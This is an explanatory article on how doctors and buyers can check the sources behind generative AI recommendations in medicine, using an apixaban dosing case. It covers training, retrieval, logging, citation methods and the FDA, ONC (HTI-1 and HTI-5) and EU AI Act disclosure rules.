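# Showing and checking the sources behind AI-generated recommendations

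## What a generative model's recommendation rests on

A generative model is a computer program that writes text in reply to text, using patterns learned from a very large body of earlier writing. Doctors, pharmacists and patients put questions to such programs, and some of the answers are recommendations, meaning that they propose a course of action for a particular person, such as starting a drug, ordering a test or referring her to a clinic. The basis of a recommendation is everything it rests on, including the documents it cites, the facts about the patient and whatever the model learned in training. Very little of this appears on the screen, so the doctor usually has to judge whether to act based on a few fluent sentences and some linked references.

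In an invented but ordinary case, a woman of 79 has severe kidney disease and atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that lets clots form in the heart and so raises the risk of stroke. Her doctor asks a model which blood thinner she should take, and the model recommends apixaban and cites a large trial. The trial is real and is known as ARISTOTLE. *Apixaban versus Warfarin in Patients with Atrial Fibrillation* (Granger, Alexander and colleagues, 2011) compared apixaban with warfarin, the older standard drug. Among the trial's 18,201 patients, those on apixaban had fewer strokes and less major bleeding, according to the summary in *Practical use of dabigatran etexilate for stroke prevention in atrial fibrillation*.

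Her kidney disease makes the choice difficult. According to the meta-analysis *Standard- Versus Reduced-Dose Apixaban and Vitamin K Antagonists*, patients with both conditions have a high risk of both stroke and bleeding, so a drug that protects her from stroke exposes her to bleeding. An editorial in the journal *Kidney360*, *Atrial Fibrillation in Advanced CKD*, describes the benefits and risks of apixaban as most uncertain in patients with the worst kidney function.

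### How the answer comes about

Before training, a model is a network of adjustable numbers, called weights, that produces nonsense. In pre-training, developers run enormous amounts of text through the network, have it predict each next token (a word or a piece of one), and adjust the weights when the prediction is wrong. The Allen Institute for AI is unusual in publishing the text it used. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every training stage for the institute's model of the same name. The model trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of crawled text, academic papers and other material, then on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge.

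Training adjusts a model's weights but doesn't keep a library of the source texts. If the ARISTOTLE report, a hundred reviews of it and a thousand forum posts about apixaban were all in the training data, each changed the same weights slightly, and no label records which of them most influenced a later sentence.

Developers then train the text predictor further, on much less material, so that it answers questions. They give it examples of good answers, reward some outputs and penalise others. For Olmo 3, this fine-tuning took about 45 billion tokens, less than one per cent of the number used in pre-training, according to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026). Although small, this stage can determine whether the model answers a question about blood thinners with a drug name, a list of options or advice to see a specialist. Medical models are also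 made by training an existing model further. Google's MedGemma 1.5 is the general model Gemma 3 with added training on medical datasets, including CT and MRI scans and tissue slides. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) warns against deploying it without further clinical fine-tuning. If a hospital follows that warning, each answer will depend on three rounds of training data: general, medical and the hospital's own.

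Information about the patient reaches the model only through the prompt, the text the model receives when her doctor asks a question. The prompt is usually longer than what the doctor typed, because the product's maker puts standing instructions before the question and software may add her age, diagnoses and laboratory results from the hospital record. This is why the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes a model from the system around it. Its example is GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components.

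A model's recommendation can depend heavily on its standing instructions. *RAG-Stress* (2026), a test of how far models rely on the documents they receive, includes two versions of one such instruction. Under the strict version, the model must treat the supplied documents as the primary source of truth, even where they look mistaken. Under the soft version, it must prefer its own knowledge where the documents conflict with well-known facts. If two products used different versions, a doctor who asked both the same question could get opposite answers from the same documents, and would probably never see the instruction that caused the difference.

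Those documents come from retrieval. Before the model answers, a program searches a collection of guidelines, journal abstracts or drug labels and adds the passages that best match the question to the prompt. The answer can then link to them. For the 79-year-old woman, the passages might include the ARISTOTLE abstract and the apixaban label. Retrieval can bring in material newer than the training data and give the doctor sources to open, but it doesn't always improve the answer. In *CLEAR* (2026), a study of medical question answering, retrieved evidence helped most where the model's trained knowledge was weak. On HealthBench, a set of health conversations, adding retrieved evidence under the default configuration lowered performance.

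To generate its reply, the model then computes a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one, and the cycle repeats. Most products pick with some randomness, so the same prompt can lead to different answers. Between July and September 2025, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (*User Beware*, 2026) asked six chatbots, mostly in their free versions, three questions about antibiotic doses in kidney failure. Each investigator also repeated the questions three times on one chatbot, with the same patient details and a fresh browser session each time. Measured against the lowest dose given, the recommended daily dose varied by 50 per cent on average for OpenEvidence, a product for clinicians, and by 469 per cent for ChatGPT. Newer versions may vary less.

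### What a log can hold, and what remains an estimate

A doctor who wants to check what the apixaban answer is based on might ask for the documents it cites, the facts about her patient that it used, the model's training data, and the results of tests on real cases. Developers can supply some of these exactly and others hardly at all.

Keeping a log is mostly enough to record the documents and patient facts given to the model. Both pass through the system as text before the model runs, so the system can store exact copies, along with the model's name and version. *AI Transparency on FHIR*, a draft guide from HL7, an organisation that sets standards for exchanging health records, has a place for the model version, system and user prompts, patient data, and reference material such as guidelines. The guide requires only a label that marks data as AI-influenced and makes the detailed record optional.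 Alu and Oluwadare (2026), in *An auditable and source-verified framework for clinical AI decision support*, propose but have not built a fuller log for clinical use, with a timestamp, the query, the patient data consulted, an identifier for each retrieved document and the final output.

Current products often disclose less than is technically easy. In tests by Hambrick and colleagues, OpenEvidence cited real and relevant sources in all 18 of its answers, but neither it nor Microsoft Copilot disclosed which version of the model had produced its answers. The reference list can also leave out passages that the system retrieved. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025) sorts the statements that a good answer must contain, and one category is statements that a retrieved passage supported but the model did not cite.

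A log of patient facts is most useful for showing what the model wasn't given. HL7 gives this as a reason to record inputs, since a reviewer can then tell which data the AI had and which it did not. For example, Pfizer's label for apixaban recommends 5 mg twice daily, and 2.5 mg twice daily for patients who meet at least two of three criteria: age 80 or over, weight 60 kg or less, and creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL or more. Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when kidneys fail, and in a woman of her age with severe kidney disease it is probably above that threshold. At 79 she doesn't meet the age criterion, so under this rule her dose would depend on her weight. But the same label has a separate rule for severe kidney impairment, based on creatinine clearance, an estimate of how fast the kidneys filter the blood. At 15 to 29 mL/min, a patient with atrial fibrillation gets 2.5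 mg regardless of weight, and below 15 the label does not recommend the drug. If her doctor typed only "severe kidney disease", the model had no clearance figure unless the software added one, and a log would show whether it did.

A log of the reasoning steps, which Alu and Oluwadare also propose, cannot reliably show a reviewer how the system combined the facts. Many models now write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and a system can store that text word for word. But the text is itself output, and the model's computation may not have followed the steps it describes. When Hambrick and colleagues asked the chatbots to explain how they had arrived at a dose, the reply sometimes contained a different dose.

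A developer can list the documents a model was trained on, but can only estimate how much each one influenced a particular answer. Ettinger and colleagues released their training data, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the public knows little about how most advanced models are developed. Measuring influence directly would mean removing a document, retraining the model and comparing the answers. Training the larger Olmo 3 model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors, at a cost that Ettinger and colleagues put at $2.75 million, and each repeat would test only one document.

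Other methods need less computation, but they don't agree with one another. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) compares a method that points to influential training examples with one that points to parts of the network, and the two gave different explanations for the same predictions. Methods that depend on shared wording may fail when someone paraphrases the question or asks it indirectly, according to *DataDignity* (2026).

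The doses that Hambrick and colleagues collected for three invented patients agreed with the literature 63 per cent of the time on average, from 28 per cent for Google Gemini to 94 per cent for OpenEvidence. These scores are exact only for the cases tested. Someone has to judge what they imply for a real patient with a different drug and a different question.

### Support and use

A doctor can read the citation to ARISTOTLE as evidence that the claim is true or as an account of where the model got the claim. In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) pointed out that researchers working on citations had been using "attribution" for the first meaning, while those working on training data had been using it for the second. They named the first kind corroborative and the second contributive. Plainer words for them are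 "support" and "use".

Worledge and colleagues define support as a function v(z, s), which equals 1 if the text of source s backs the stretch of output z and 0 if it does not. They offer three readings of "backs": the same words occur in the source, the statement is a fair paraphrase of it, or the statement follows from it. Support doesn't depend on who or what wrote the statement, so the same sources would support the same sentence if another model or a medical student had written it.

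A model used a source if retraining it without that source would change its answer to the same question so that the new answer no longer supports the original one. Worledge and colleagues illustrate this with a model that gives the Moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres. The removed document counts as a contributor if the retrained model answers "at least 3,000 kilometres", but not if it answers "3,475,000 metres", which means the same as the original. Existing methods mostly measure the change in the probability the model assigns to the original wording, which can change even when the meaning of the answer does not.

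Worledge and colleagues define use only for training documents and leave text in the prompt to an appendix. The same comparison also works for a retrieved passage and takes much less computation. It involves deleting the passage, running the question again several times to allow for randomness, and seeing whether the answer changes.

Two sentences about the woman of 79 show how the tests can disagree. Suppose the answer contains the line "apixaban prevented more strokes than warfarin", with a link to ARISTOTLE. The trial report backs it. Now delete the retrieved abstract, and suppose the model writes the same line, because accounts of a famous trial from 2011 were all over its training data. The citation passes the test of support and fails the test of use. (The trial may still have shaped the answer through training. The retrieved copy did not.)

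Next the doctor asks about the dose, and the model answers "2.5 mg twice daily, because her creatinine is above 1.5 mg/dL", with a link to the label. Suppose the model would have answered 5 mg without the label in the prompt, so we know it used the label. But under the label, a creatinine above 1.5 mg/dL justifies the lower dose only if the patient also meets a second criterion or has a creatinine clearance of 15 to 29 mL/min. The label therefore does not support the reason given, even if the lower dose turns out to be right for her.

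*When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (2026), a study of biomedical question answering, lists among its limitations that a model may answer correctly from trained knowledge without using the retrieved documents. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) reports a direct test that replaced the retrieved evidence with irrelevant text. A medical model rewarded only for correct final answers lost 5.18 points of accuracy, while a version trained to rely on its evidence lost 16.62, falling from 75.12 to 58.50. These are averages over many questions, and an answer can change without turning from right to wrong, so they can't show whether a model used any single citation. They do make it unsafe to assume that an answer depends on a given retrieved document.

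To rely on a sentence today, a doctor needs the cited source to support it, but whether the model used that source matters when the sources change. If a hospital replaces an outdated guideline in its collection, a model that was answering from its weights may keep giving the old advice with a link to the new guideline beside it.

### What a careful clinician would ask

Before acting on the apixaban recommendation, her doctor would want to know:

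1. Does the text of the trial report back the sentence that cites it?
2. Would the model have recommended apixaban without that report in the prompt? If so, on what basis?
3. Which facts about this woman did the model receive? Was her kidney function there as a number, or only as the word "severe"? Was her weight there?
4. Would a woman of 79 with healthy kidneys have got the same answer?
5. Did the trial include patients with kidneys like hers, and enough of them to learn anything from?
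6. Is there later evidence, or a guideline, that the search missed or the answer left out?
7. Whose writing and whose medical records trained the model, and how many older women with failing kidneys are among them?
8. Has anyone tested this version of the system on patients like hers, in this hospital or one that resembles it?

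## Listing what must be shown, and what the rules require

Her doctor can't answer most of those eight questions without material from the company behind the software, so a buyer needs to know what to ask for. The most useful official list is in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices. The agency issued it on January 6 and reissued it on January 29 with a minor correction.

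FDA wrote the guidance to explain which decision-support software it regulates. The guidance covers disclosure because US law exempts some of this software from regulation if, among other conditions, doctors can review the basis of its recommendations for themselves.

### When software is not a medical device

In December 2016 Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which, as FDA summarises it, took certain decision-support software out of the legal definition of a medical device. To qualify, a software function must meet all four of these criteria:

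1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns and signals from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. Its purpose is to support or give recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
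4. Its purpose is to let that professional independently review the basis of the recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

Software that meets all four criteria is not a device, so FDA's requirements for devices, including clearance or approval before sale, don't apply to it. Software that helps with diagnosis or treatment and fails even one criterion is a device. The developer can still sell it, but must meet the device requirements unless FDA has announced that it doesn't intend to enforce them for that kind of software.

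The four criteria are law, but FDA states that its guidance on how to meet them creates no legally enforceable duties and that "should" marks a recommendation. A developer may therefore satisfy the review criterion in another way, as long as doctors can in fact review the basis for the software's recommendations. Because the law refers to the software's purpose, a tool could qualify even if none of its users ever opened a source.

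In an FDA example close to the case of the 79-year-old woman, software takes a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation from a heart-monitor report and gives the doctor a prioritised list of treatments. That software meets the criterion on recommendations. It is less clear whether a model that outputs only apixaban would. FDA regards a specific treatment output or directive as going beyond a recommendation, but it does not intend to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. A developer might find it hard to argue that the woman has only one appropriate option, because severe kidney disease makes the benefits and risks of apixaban uncertain.

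The criterion on medical information raises a separate problem for generative models. FDA counts peer-reviewed studies, guidelines, textbooks and approved drug labels as medical information, along with other material independently verified as accurate and reliable. A model's training data may also contain forum posts and out-of-date reviews. In one of FDA's examples, software that drafts a radiology report summary containing a diagnostic recommendation is a device if it draws on information that no one can verify as coming from accepted sources. A product that answers from a fixed collection of guidelines therefore probably has a better claim to the exemption than one that relies on what its model learned in training.

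A tool for urgent decisions cannot qualify for the exemption, however much information it provides about its recommendations. FDA reasons that a doctor who has to act at once is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation, and that urgency increases automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion without enough checking. Software that searches patient records for signs of stroke or sepsis and raises an alarm is therefore a device. So is software that estimates the likelihood of digoxin poisoning and indicates the antidote for patients at high risk. Choosing a long-term blood thinner at a clinic appointment is usually not urgent, but treating a major bleed caused by the drug would be.

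Tools for patients fall outside the exemption because Congress limited it to recommendations made to health care professionals. If the developer of the blood-thinner tool offered the same function to the woman, it would be a device, however well it showed its sources. FDA says it supports wider access to such tools and will apply its existing policies to them. Under those policies, it does not enforce device requirements for some low-risk software.

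### What FDA recommends showing

FDA's recommendations for the review criterion amount to a checklist. Most items concern the software in general, and a developer can write them once for each version, in the product or its labelling. The rest concern the individual patient and have to appear with each recommendation.

The general part starts with the product's purpose, the professionals who should use it and the patients it is for. "Adults with atrial fibrillation" would be a vague description, since the doctor couldn't tell whether the developer meant to include patients with severe kidney disease. A better description would include a limit on kidney function, such as the lowest creatinine clearance among the patients the developer tested the software on.

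The developer should then list the medical information the software needs and explain in plain language how to obtain each item, why it is relevant and how good the data must be. For creatinine clearance, the developer might name the formula to use and state how recent the blood test must be. A generative product with a chat window has no fixed set of inputs to document, because the doctor can type anything. Its developer could still list the facts that each common type of question requires and have the software prompt the doctor for any that are missing.

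The longest item is a plain-language account of how the developer built and validated the system. FDA wants it to cover the general approach, which might be a meta-analysis of clinical studies, an expert panel, a statistical model or a form of AI. It should describe the data well enough for a doctor to judge whether they represent her patients, with details such as sex, ethnicity, disease conditions and the sites that collected the data. It should also show whether the developer followed good practice, such as keeping development data separate from validation data. Finally, it should give the results of the validation studies and identify any groups of patients in whom the system's performance is untested or highly variable.

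A company that builds on another firm's general model may be unable to supply all of this, because it may not know what that firm's training data contained. The company can still describe the documents that its product searches and the tests it ran on the finished system.

The patient-specific part of the checklist covers what the software knows and doesn't know about the person in question. FDA recommends flagging missing, corrupted or unexpected values, and it adds that doctors benefit from seeing how the software applied its logic to the patient, for example by matching her data to the criteria in a guideline. For the dose of apixaban, the screen might show these (invented) entries:

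- Age: 79, below the label's threshold of 80
- Creatinine: 2.1 mg/dL, above the label's threshold of 1.5
- Weight: not in the record
- Creatinine clearance: not in the record

Her doctor could see from these four lines that the software had no sound basis for choosing between 5 mg and 2.5 mg, and would know which two numbers to look up. Even an accurate explanation of apixaban's benefits would not have given the doctor this information.

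FDA also recommends that developers identify the underlying sources, with the date or version of any guideline, and make them available to the user. The agency makes no exception for complex or proprietary software. A developer can keep its method a trade secret, but FDA may then regulate the software as a device.

Following all this literally could give the doctor too much text to read. FDA therefore advises developers to put the information that matters most to the decision first and to make further detail available for doctors who want it. It adds that developers may in some cases need to test with users whether the presentation works.

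### Tools that pass and tools that fail

Two worked examples in the guidance show how much disclosure FDA considers enough. In the first, a tool for end-stage kidney disease uses the diagnosis, laboratory results and demographic details in a patient's record to give the doctor a list of treatment options drawn from practice guidelines. In the second, a tool uses a patient's record, including her latest mammography report, to list options for follow-up after her annual mammogram. FDA exempts the kidney tool but treats the mammography tool as a device, even though in both cases the developer clearly identifies the intended use, users and patients, the decision is not urgent, and the doctor has the time and training to study the evidence.

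The developer of the kidney tool identifies the inputs and sets quality requirements so that the software can extract the right data from the record. The developer also describes in plain language how it developed and validated the algorithm, and names the guidelines, which contain enough information about how they were written and the clinical studies behind each option. With each list of treatments, the doctor sees how her patient's details match the guideline's criteria and whether any expected information was missing from the record.

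The mammography tool comes with what might look like stronger credentials. Its developer trained the algorithm on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites and reports a summary of its performance, measured by later cancer detection with further imaging and biopsy. FDA finds three gaps:

- The developer does not adequately disclose the inputs, so the doctor can't tell what the software considers from the patient's record or from the radiologist's report.
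- The developer gives no details on whether the development and validation data were independent of each other, including how the cases were distributed across sites, breast density and ethnicity. Without them the doctor can't judge whether the results generalise.
- The doctor receives the recommendations but no information about the key variables that influenced them.

A training set of 100,000 cases could still be a poor guide to a particular patient. If 90,000 of them came from one of ten sites, a hospital with a mostly white population, the other nine would add little, and the total would not show this. If some women were in both the development and the validation data, the reported performance would probably be better than a doctor could expect with new patients.

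The comparison is a little unfair to the mammography tool, because the kidney tool's recommendations needed much less explanation. The reasons for them were already in published guidelines that doctors can read. The mammography algorithm learned its patterns from cases, and nobody had written those patterns down. A generative model answering from its training also relies on patterns that nobody has written down. Adding links to guidelines makes it more like the kidney tool only if its recommendation follows from those guidelines.

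For a generative model, the gap about key variables is probably the hardest to close. The model's explanation of which facts mattered may not match how it reached the answer, so a developer could instead change one fact at a time, rerun the question and report which changes altered the recommendation. If the model gives the same answer for a woman with healthy kidneys, the doctor should know that before prescribing.

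Two more of FDA's examples are closer to a model that cites trials, because both tools search a database of clinical studies and rank treatments by their reported outcomes, one for cancer and the other for depression. The cancer tool is exempt. Its users can see the full reports, how the developer selected the studies, and a short summary of each study's strength, including the number of patients, outcomes, comparison group and whether the study was randomised. They can also see which studies most closely match the patient, and the warnings from the drug labels. FDA treats the depression tool as a device because its users cannot get the full reports and the software does not point out the closest studies or considerations such as label warnings.

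A link to the ARISTOTLE abstract would not meet this standard, because the doctor needs the full report to find out how many patients had kidney function like this woman's. A link to a paywalled article arguably wouldn't meet it either if the hospital has no subscription.

### The 31 source attributes

FDA's recommendations affect developers who want to stay outside device regulation. A separate US rule, HTI-1, required disclosures about predictive tools in electronic health records, whether or not the tools were devices. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs a certification programme for health-record software, issued the rule. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals and clinicians need certified software to avoid cuts to their Medicare payments, as National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for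 Health IT Certification* (2026) explains. In 2024, 99 per cent of hospitals and 91 per cent of physicians reported having a certified system, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026).

ONC published HTI-1 in January 2024, and its disclosure duties applied from the start of 2025. The duties covered technology that learns relationships from training data and uses them to produce a prediction, recommendation or similar output. ONC's guide for developers (2024) includes both large language models and much simpler risk calculators in this definition. It does not include a body-mass-index calculator, because the formula does not come from training data.

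The rule called the items of information "source attributes". The same guide counts 31 of them for predictive tools, and 13 for tools that follow fixed rules. The regulation sorts the 31 into nine groups:

- the developer, the source of funding, and what kind of output the tool produces (4 attributes)
- the intended use, patients and users, and the tool's intended role in the decision (4)
- uses and populations to avoid, and known risks and limits (2)
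- the criteria for including patients in the training data, how representative the data are, how relevant they are to the place of use, and whether demographic and social variables serve as inputs (4)
- the steps taken to make the output fair and reduce bias (2)
- external validation, meaning who tested the tool on data from elsewhere, where, how and on which patients (4)
- measured validity and fairness, both on data from the same source as the training data and on outside data, with references to any studies of patient outcomes (5)
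- monitoring after installation, including results on local data (4)
- the schedule for updates and corrections (2)

A hospital could compare two sepsis predictors attribute by attribute. But the attributes described each tool as a whole, so they were much less useful for checking a single answer. None of the 31 would have shown the doctor which trial supported a sentence about apixaban, or whether the model had received her patient's weight. The 13 attributes for rule-based tools did include a citation for the research or guideline behind the rule.

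HTI-1 also left large gaps in coverage. Developers of certified software had to supply the information only for tools they provided as part of their certified product, including tools they had taken over from other companies. If a doctor opened an independent chatbot in her browser, the rule did not require its maker to tell her anything. A hospital that built or bought its own model could record attributes for it in the certified software but did not have to.

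No one tested the disclosures before certification. ONC told developers to attest that they complied, and stated that it had no test tool or procedure for checking this. For some attributes, including those on external validation, a developer could say that the information was not available. That is still useful to a buyer, who learns that the vendor has no external validation to show.

Besides the attributes, developers had to analyse and reduce the risks of each predictive tool they supplied, set policies for the data it used, and publish a summary of these practices. They also had to keep the descriptions up to date.

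### Why ONC removed them

ONC has withdrawn these requirements. HHS proposed the rule, known as HTI-5, in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025) on December 29, 2025. ONC published the final version, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), on October 28, 2026, effective December 28. It removes the source attributes for predictive and rule-based tools, the risk-management practices, and the duty to review and update those attributes and practices.

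ONC made these cuts as part of a wider reduction. It had proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria, but removed 14, revised seven and kept 39. The agency argues in its statement of purpose (Federal Register, vol. 91, p. 67917) that less regulation will give developers more time for their customers' needs, and that lower barriers to certification will increase competition and choice. The US health department expects the whole rule to save more than $1.5 billion, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026).

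National Law Review reports that ONC relied on developers' reports that most clinical users did not engage with the source attributes. This is a serious objection to any disclosure rule, since a description that nobody reads costs money and protects no one. But the evidence came from the companies that had to pay for the disclosure. HTI-1 had also required developers to open the descriptions only to "a limited set of identified users", so low interest among most clinicians is a weak test of their value. The natural readers are the few people in a hospital who choose and monitor its software. If a pharmacist in that group reads the validation results once and rejects a poor tool, she protects every patient it would have been used on.

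Hospitals opposed the change. ONC received more than 6,400 comments on the proposal, and the American Hospital Association asked it to keep the decision-support criterion as it was, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026). Legal 500 reports that hospital and clinician commenters objected that without standard disclosures they would have to vet AI themselves. Commenters also expected the deregulation as a whole to leave them verifying software and negotiating for functions that certification had guaranteed, and they warned that some of those functions might return as paid extras.

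ONC responded to the general complaint mainly by discussing cost. It said that customers probably already pay for the removed functions in the price of their software, and that separate charges would at least show them what each function costs. According to Legal 500, ONC does not assume that prices will fall, because it expects developers to invest their savings. Comparing prices does little to help a small hospital whose vendor won't release its validation results. ONC has also said it may return to AI oversight in later rules, possibly in HTI-6, which could be proposed before the end of 2026.

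The remaining parts of the decision-support criterion have little to do with the basis of a recommendation. Certified software must still support decision tools, let rule-based tools use data such as medications and allergies, and let users give feedback on rule-based tools. Outside the certification programme, developers of predictive tools may have duties under customer contracts, FDA requirements and nondiscrimination laws, as National Law Review points out.

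For most hospitals, the practical way to get these descriptions is now through the vendor contract. HTI-5 does not require vendors to delete the descriptions they wrote for HTI-1, so a hospital can ask for them and write the 31 attributes into its next agreement. The agreement should also require the vendor to keep the descriptions up to date. Otherwise the hospital may rely on a 2025 description of a model that the vendor replaced in 2027.

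### The European duties

The European Union has made a similar list binding. Article 13 of its AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to AI systems it classes as high-risk. Providers must design these systems so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. They must also supply instructions for use, which cover the system's purpose, its accuracy and the metrics used to measure it, known circumstances that may create risks, and the measures for human oversight. The instructions also cover planned changes, maintenance, and how to collect and interpret the system's logs.

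Some of the items most relevant to a doctor are conditional. The provider must describe the input data, the training and test data, and performance for particular groups of people only "when appropriate", and must explain how to interpret the output only "where applicable". A provider could use these phrases to justify saying little. Article 13 also doesn't require links from individual statements to documents. Separate provisions cover what developers of general-purpose models must publish about their training data.

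These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on July 27, 2026, postponed them until December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists individually, such as triage of emergency patients, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. In the Act as adopted, those products include medical devices.

### A checklist for builders and buyers

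The table compares the items a developer might disclose with the three lists. The FDA entries are recommendations for developers seeking the exemption for their software, and the HTI-1 entries lapse on December 28, 2026. A change in the model version or the standing instructions can change the answer, but none of the lists includes either, so a buyer has to ask for them separately.

| What to disclose | FDA's review criterion | HTI-1, predictive tools | EU AI Act, Article 13 |
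|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose, users and patients | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Uses to avoid and known limits | Limits only | Yes | Yes |
| Developer and funding | No | Yes | Developer only |
| Required inputs and their quality | Yes | Only whether demographic and social variables are inputs | When appropriate |
| Method in plain language | Yes | In part | In part |
| Training data and whom they represent | Yes | Yes | When appropriate |
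| Validation on independent data | Yes | Yes, or a note that none is available | In part |
| Performance in subgroups | Yes | Yes, as measures of fairness | When appropriate |
| Cited sources, with date or version | Yes | No (rule-based tools only) | No |
| Facts about this patient, including missing ones | Yes | No | No |
| How those facts led to the recommendation | Yes | No | Where applicable |
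| Monitoring and updates | No | Yes | Yes |
| Human oversight and logs | No | Intended role in the decision only | Yes |
| Model version and standing instructions | No | No | No |

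## Attaching sources to each statement

Developers who follow FDA's checklist have to identify the sources behind a recommendation, and a generative product can attach them in three ways. The model can write references from what it learned in training, it can cite passages that a search found before it answered, or the software can look for supporting documents after the answer is finished. All three methods put a similar-looking link or numbered reference beside a sentence on screen, but what a doctor can safely assume about it depends on which method the product used.

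### References from memory

A model without search writes a reference one token at a time, as it writes everything else, and doesn't check the result against a catalogue. If a doctor asks for evidence on apixaban, it produces a likely surname, another surname that often appears beside it, a journal that publishes such trials and a plausible year. For ARISTOTLE the result will probably be right, because so many articles cite that trial in almost the same words. A smaller paper on apixaban in patients with kidney failure may appear only a few times in the training data, so the model may learn what cardiology references look like without learning that one. It can then combine real authors, a real journal and a suitable title into a reference to an article that doesn't exist.

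*MedCite* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on biomedical yes/no questions and told them to add a citation to every statement. The references from two small open models, one general and one medical, were mostly incorrect, invented or badly formatted. GPT-4o, a larger commercial model, formatted its references well, but they all dated from before 2018. Newer models may recall references better, but a doctor still can't assume that a reference recalled by a model exists until somebody has looked it up.

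### Passages retrieved before the answer

When a product retrieves passages before the model answers, the software numbers each passage as it adds them to the prompt. The model places a passage number after each statement in its answer. The software then replaces each number with the title and link it stored for that passage.

In a product built like this, the model never writes the reference, so it can't misspell an author's name or invent a trial there. If it cites passage 9 when the prompt contained only five passages, the software can catch the error. A product that lets the model write the full reference lacks this protection, even if it searches first. Masanneck, Epping and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting*, found no meaningful invention of sources in any of the four search-based products they tested. They add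 that in their group's earlier study, *Evaluating base and retrieval augmented LLMs with document or online support* (2025), a product with web search was the only system that invented no sources.

The doctor can therefore assume that the document exists and that the system retrieved it, but not that it supports the sentence. Suppose the prompt contains the ARISTOTLE abstract and the model writes "apixaban is safe in severe kidney disease", a claim it picked up in training, and puts the abstract's citation number after it. The link leads to a real trial, but the citation is wrong because the abstract doesn't support the claim. This error is harder to catch than an invented paper, because searching for the title won't reveal it and someone has to read the source.

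### Searching for support afterwards

The software can also look for sources after the model has answered. It splits the answer into statements, uses each statement as a search query and attaches the documents that match best. Sometimes a second model first discards documents that don't support the statement. Again the documents exist, and if the second model filters correctly, they also support the text. But they can't show where a statement came from, because the model wrote it before the search ran.

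This method is biased towards sources that agree with the statement. A search for "apixaban is safe in severe kidney disease" will tend to return papers that support the claim, and a filter that keeps only supporting documents will remove any that cast doubt on it. The doctor might see three good links and no sign that other researchers disagree.

Documents found after the answer is written also do nothing to improve it. On PubMedQA, a set of questions about research abstracts, GPT-4o was right 76 per cent of the time when Wang and colleagues retrieved passages first, and 51 per cent when it answered before the search. On BioASQ's yes/no questions, the figures were 93 and 88 per cent. Yet the less accurate answers, written before the search, had much better citations. Their citation recall, the share of statements that their citations fully back, was 80 per cent on BioASQ, against 54 per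 cent for answers that cited passages retrieved first. Wang and colleagues explain that these scores measure only whether a document backs a statement, even if the statement is irrelevant to the question.

Their own method combines the two searches. The model answers from retrieved passages and cites them. The software then searches again for each statement and merges the two sets of citations. With GPT-4o, this kept the higher accuracy and raised citation recall to about 85 per cent on both question sets, according to an automated judge. However, the merged list mixes documents from the model's prompt with documents the model never received, and a reviewer can tell them apart only if the software labels them.

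### Which documents the search can reach

A product can cite only what its search can find. A search of the open web can find news sites, blogs and health portals as well as guidelines, and developers have to decide whether to include these other sources.

Masanneck and colleagues measured what difference this makes, using 130 questions based on the guidelines of the American Academy of Neurology, half of them factual and half about patient cases. They asked each of three versions of Perplexity, a commercial search assistant, every question four times with the whole web available and four times with the search limited to the academy's website and its journals' website. They also asked OpenEvidence the same questions for comparison. Two neurologists, who didn't know which system had written each answer, rated all 3,640 answers as correct, inaccurate or wrong, and a third settled their disagreements.

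| System | Correct, open web | Correct, two neurology sites only |
|---|---|---|
| Sonar (basic version) | 60% | 78% |
| Sonar-Pro | 80% | 88% |
| Sonar-Reasoning-Pro | 81% | 89% |
| OpenEvidence (own index of medical literature) | 82% | not tested |

Limiting the search raised the share of correct answers by 8 to 18 percentage points, with the largest gain for the weakest version. It had less effect on dangerous errors. About one in eight of Sonar's open-web answers was wrong, and the limit cut that share by a third. In the two stronger versions, the share of wrong answers hardly changed, and the gain came from answers that moved from "inaccurate" to "correct".

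The type of source also mattered most for the weakest version, Sonar. The odds of a better rating halved when Sonar cited at least one non-professional page and more than doubled when it cited the academy or its journals. Neither made a significant difference for Sonar-Reasoning-Pro, perhaps because a stronger model is better at ignoring poor material.

The test favoured the limited search. The researchers based the questions on the academy's guidelines, which the two permitted sites publish, so the limit directed each system to the answers. However, the questions were newly written, and the cases required a system to apply several recommendations at once. A hospital can expect a similar gain only if its chosen sites cover the questions its doctors ask. The comparison with OpenEvidence is even weaker, because OpenEvidence wasn't directed to those sites and its score didn't differ significantly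 from those of the stronger Perplexity versions on the limited search.

*A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* has the same weakness. Its questions came from the same German oral surgery guideline that the models were given to search. Access to the guideline reduced hallucinated content from 42 to 4 per cent, as scored by an automated judge. Here too, accuracy improved mainly in the weaker models.

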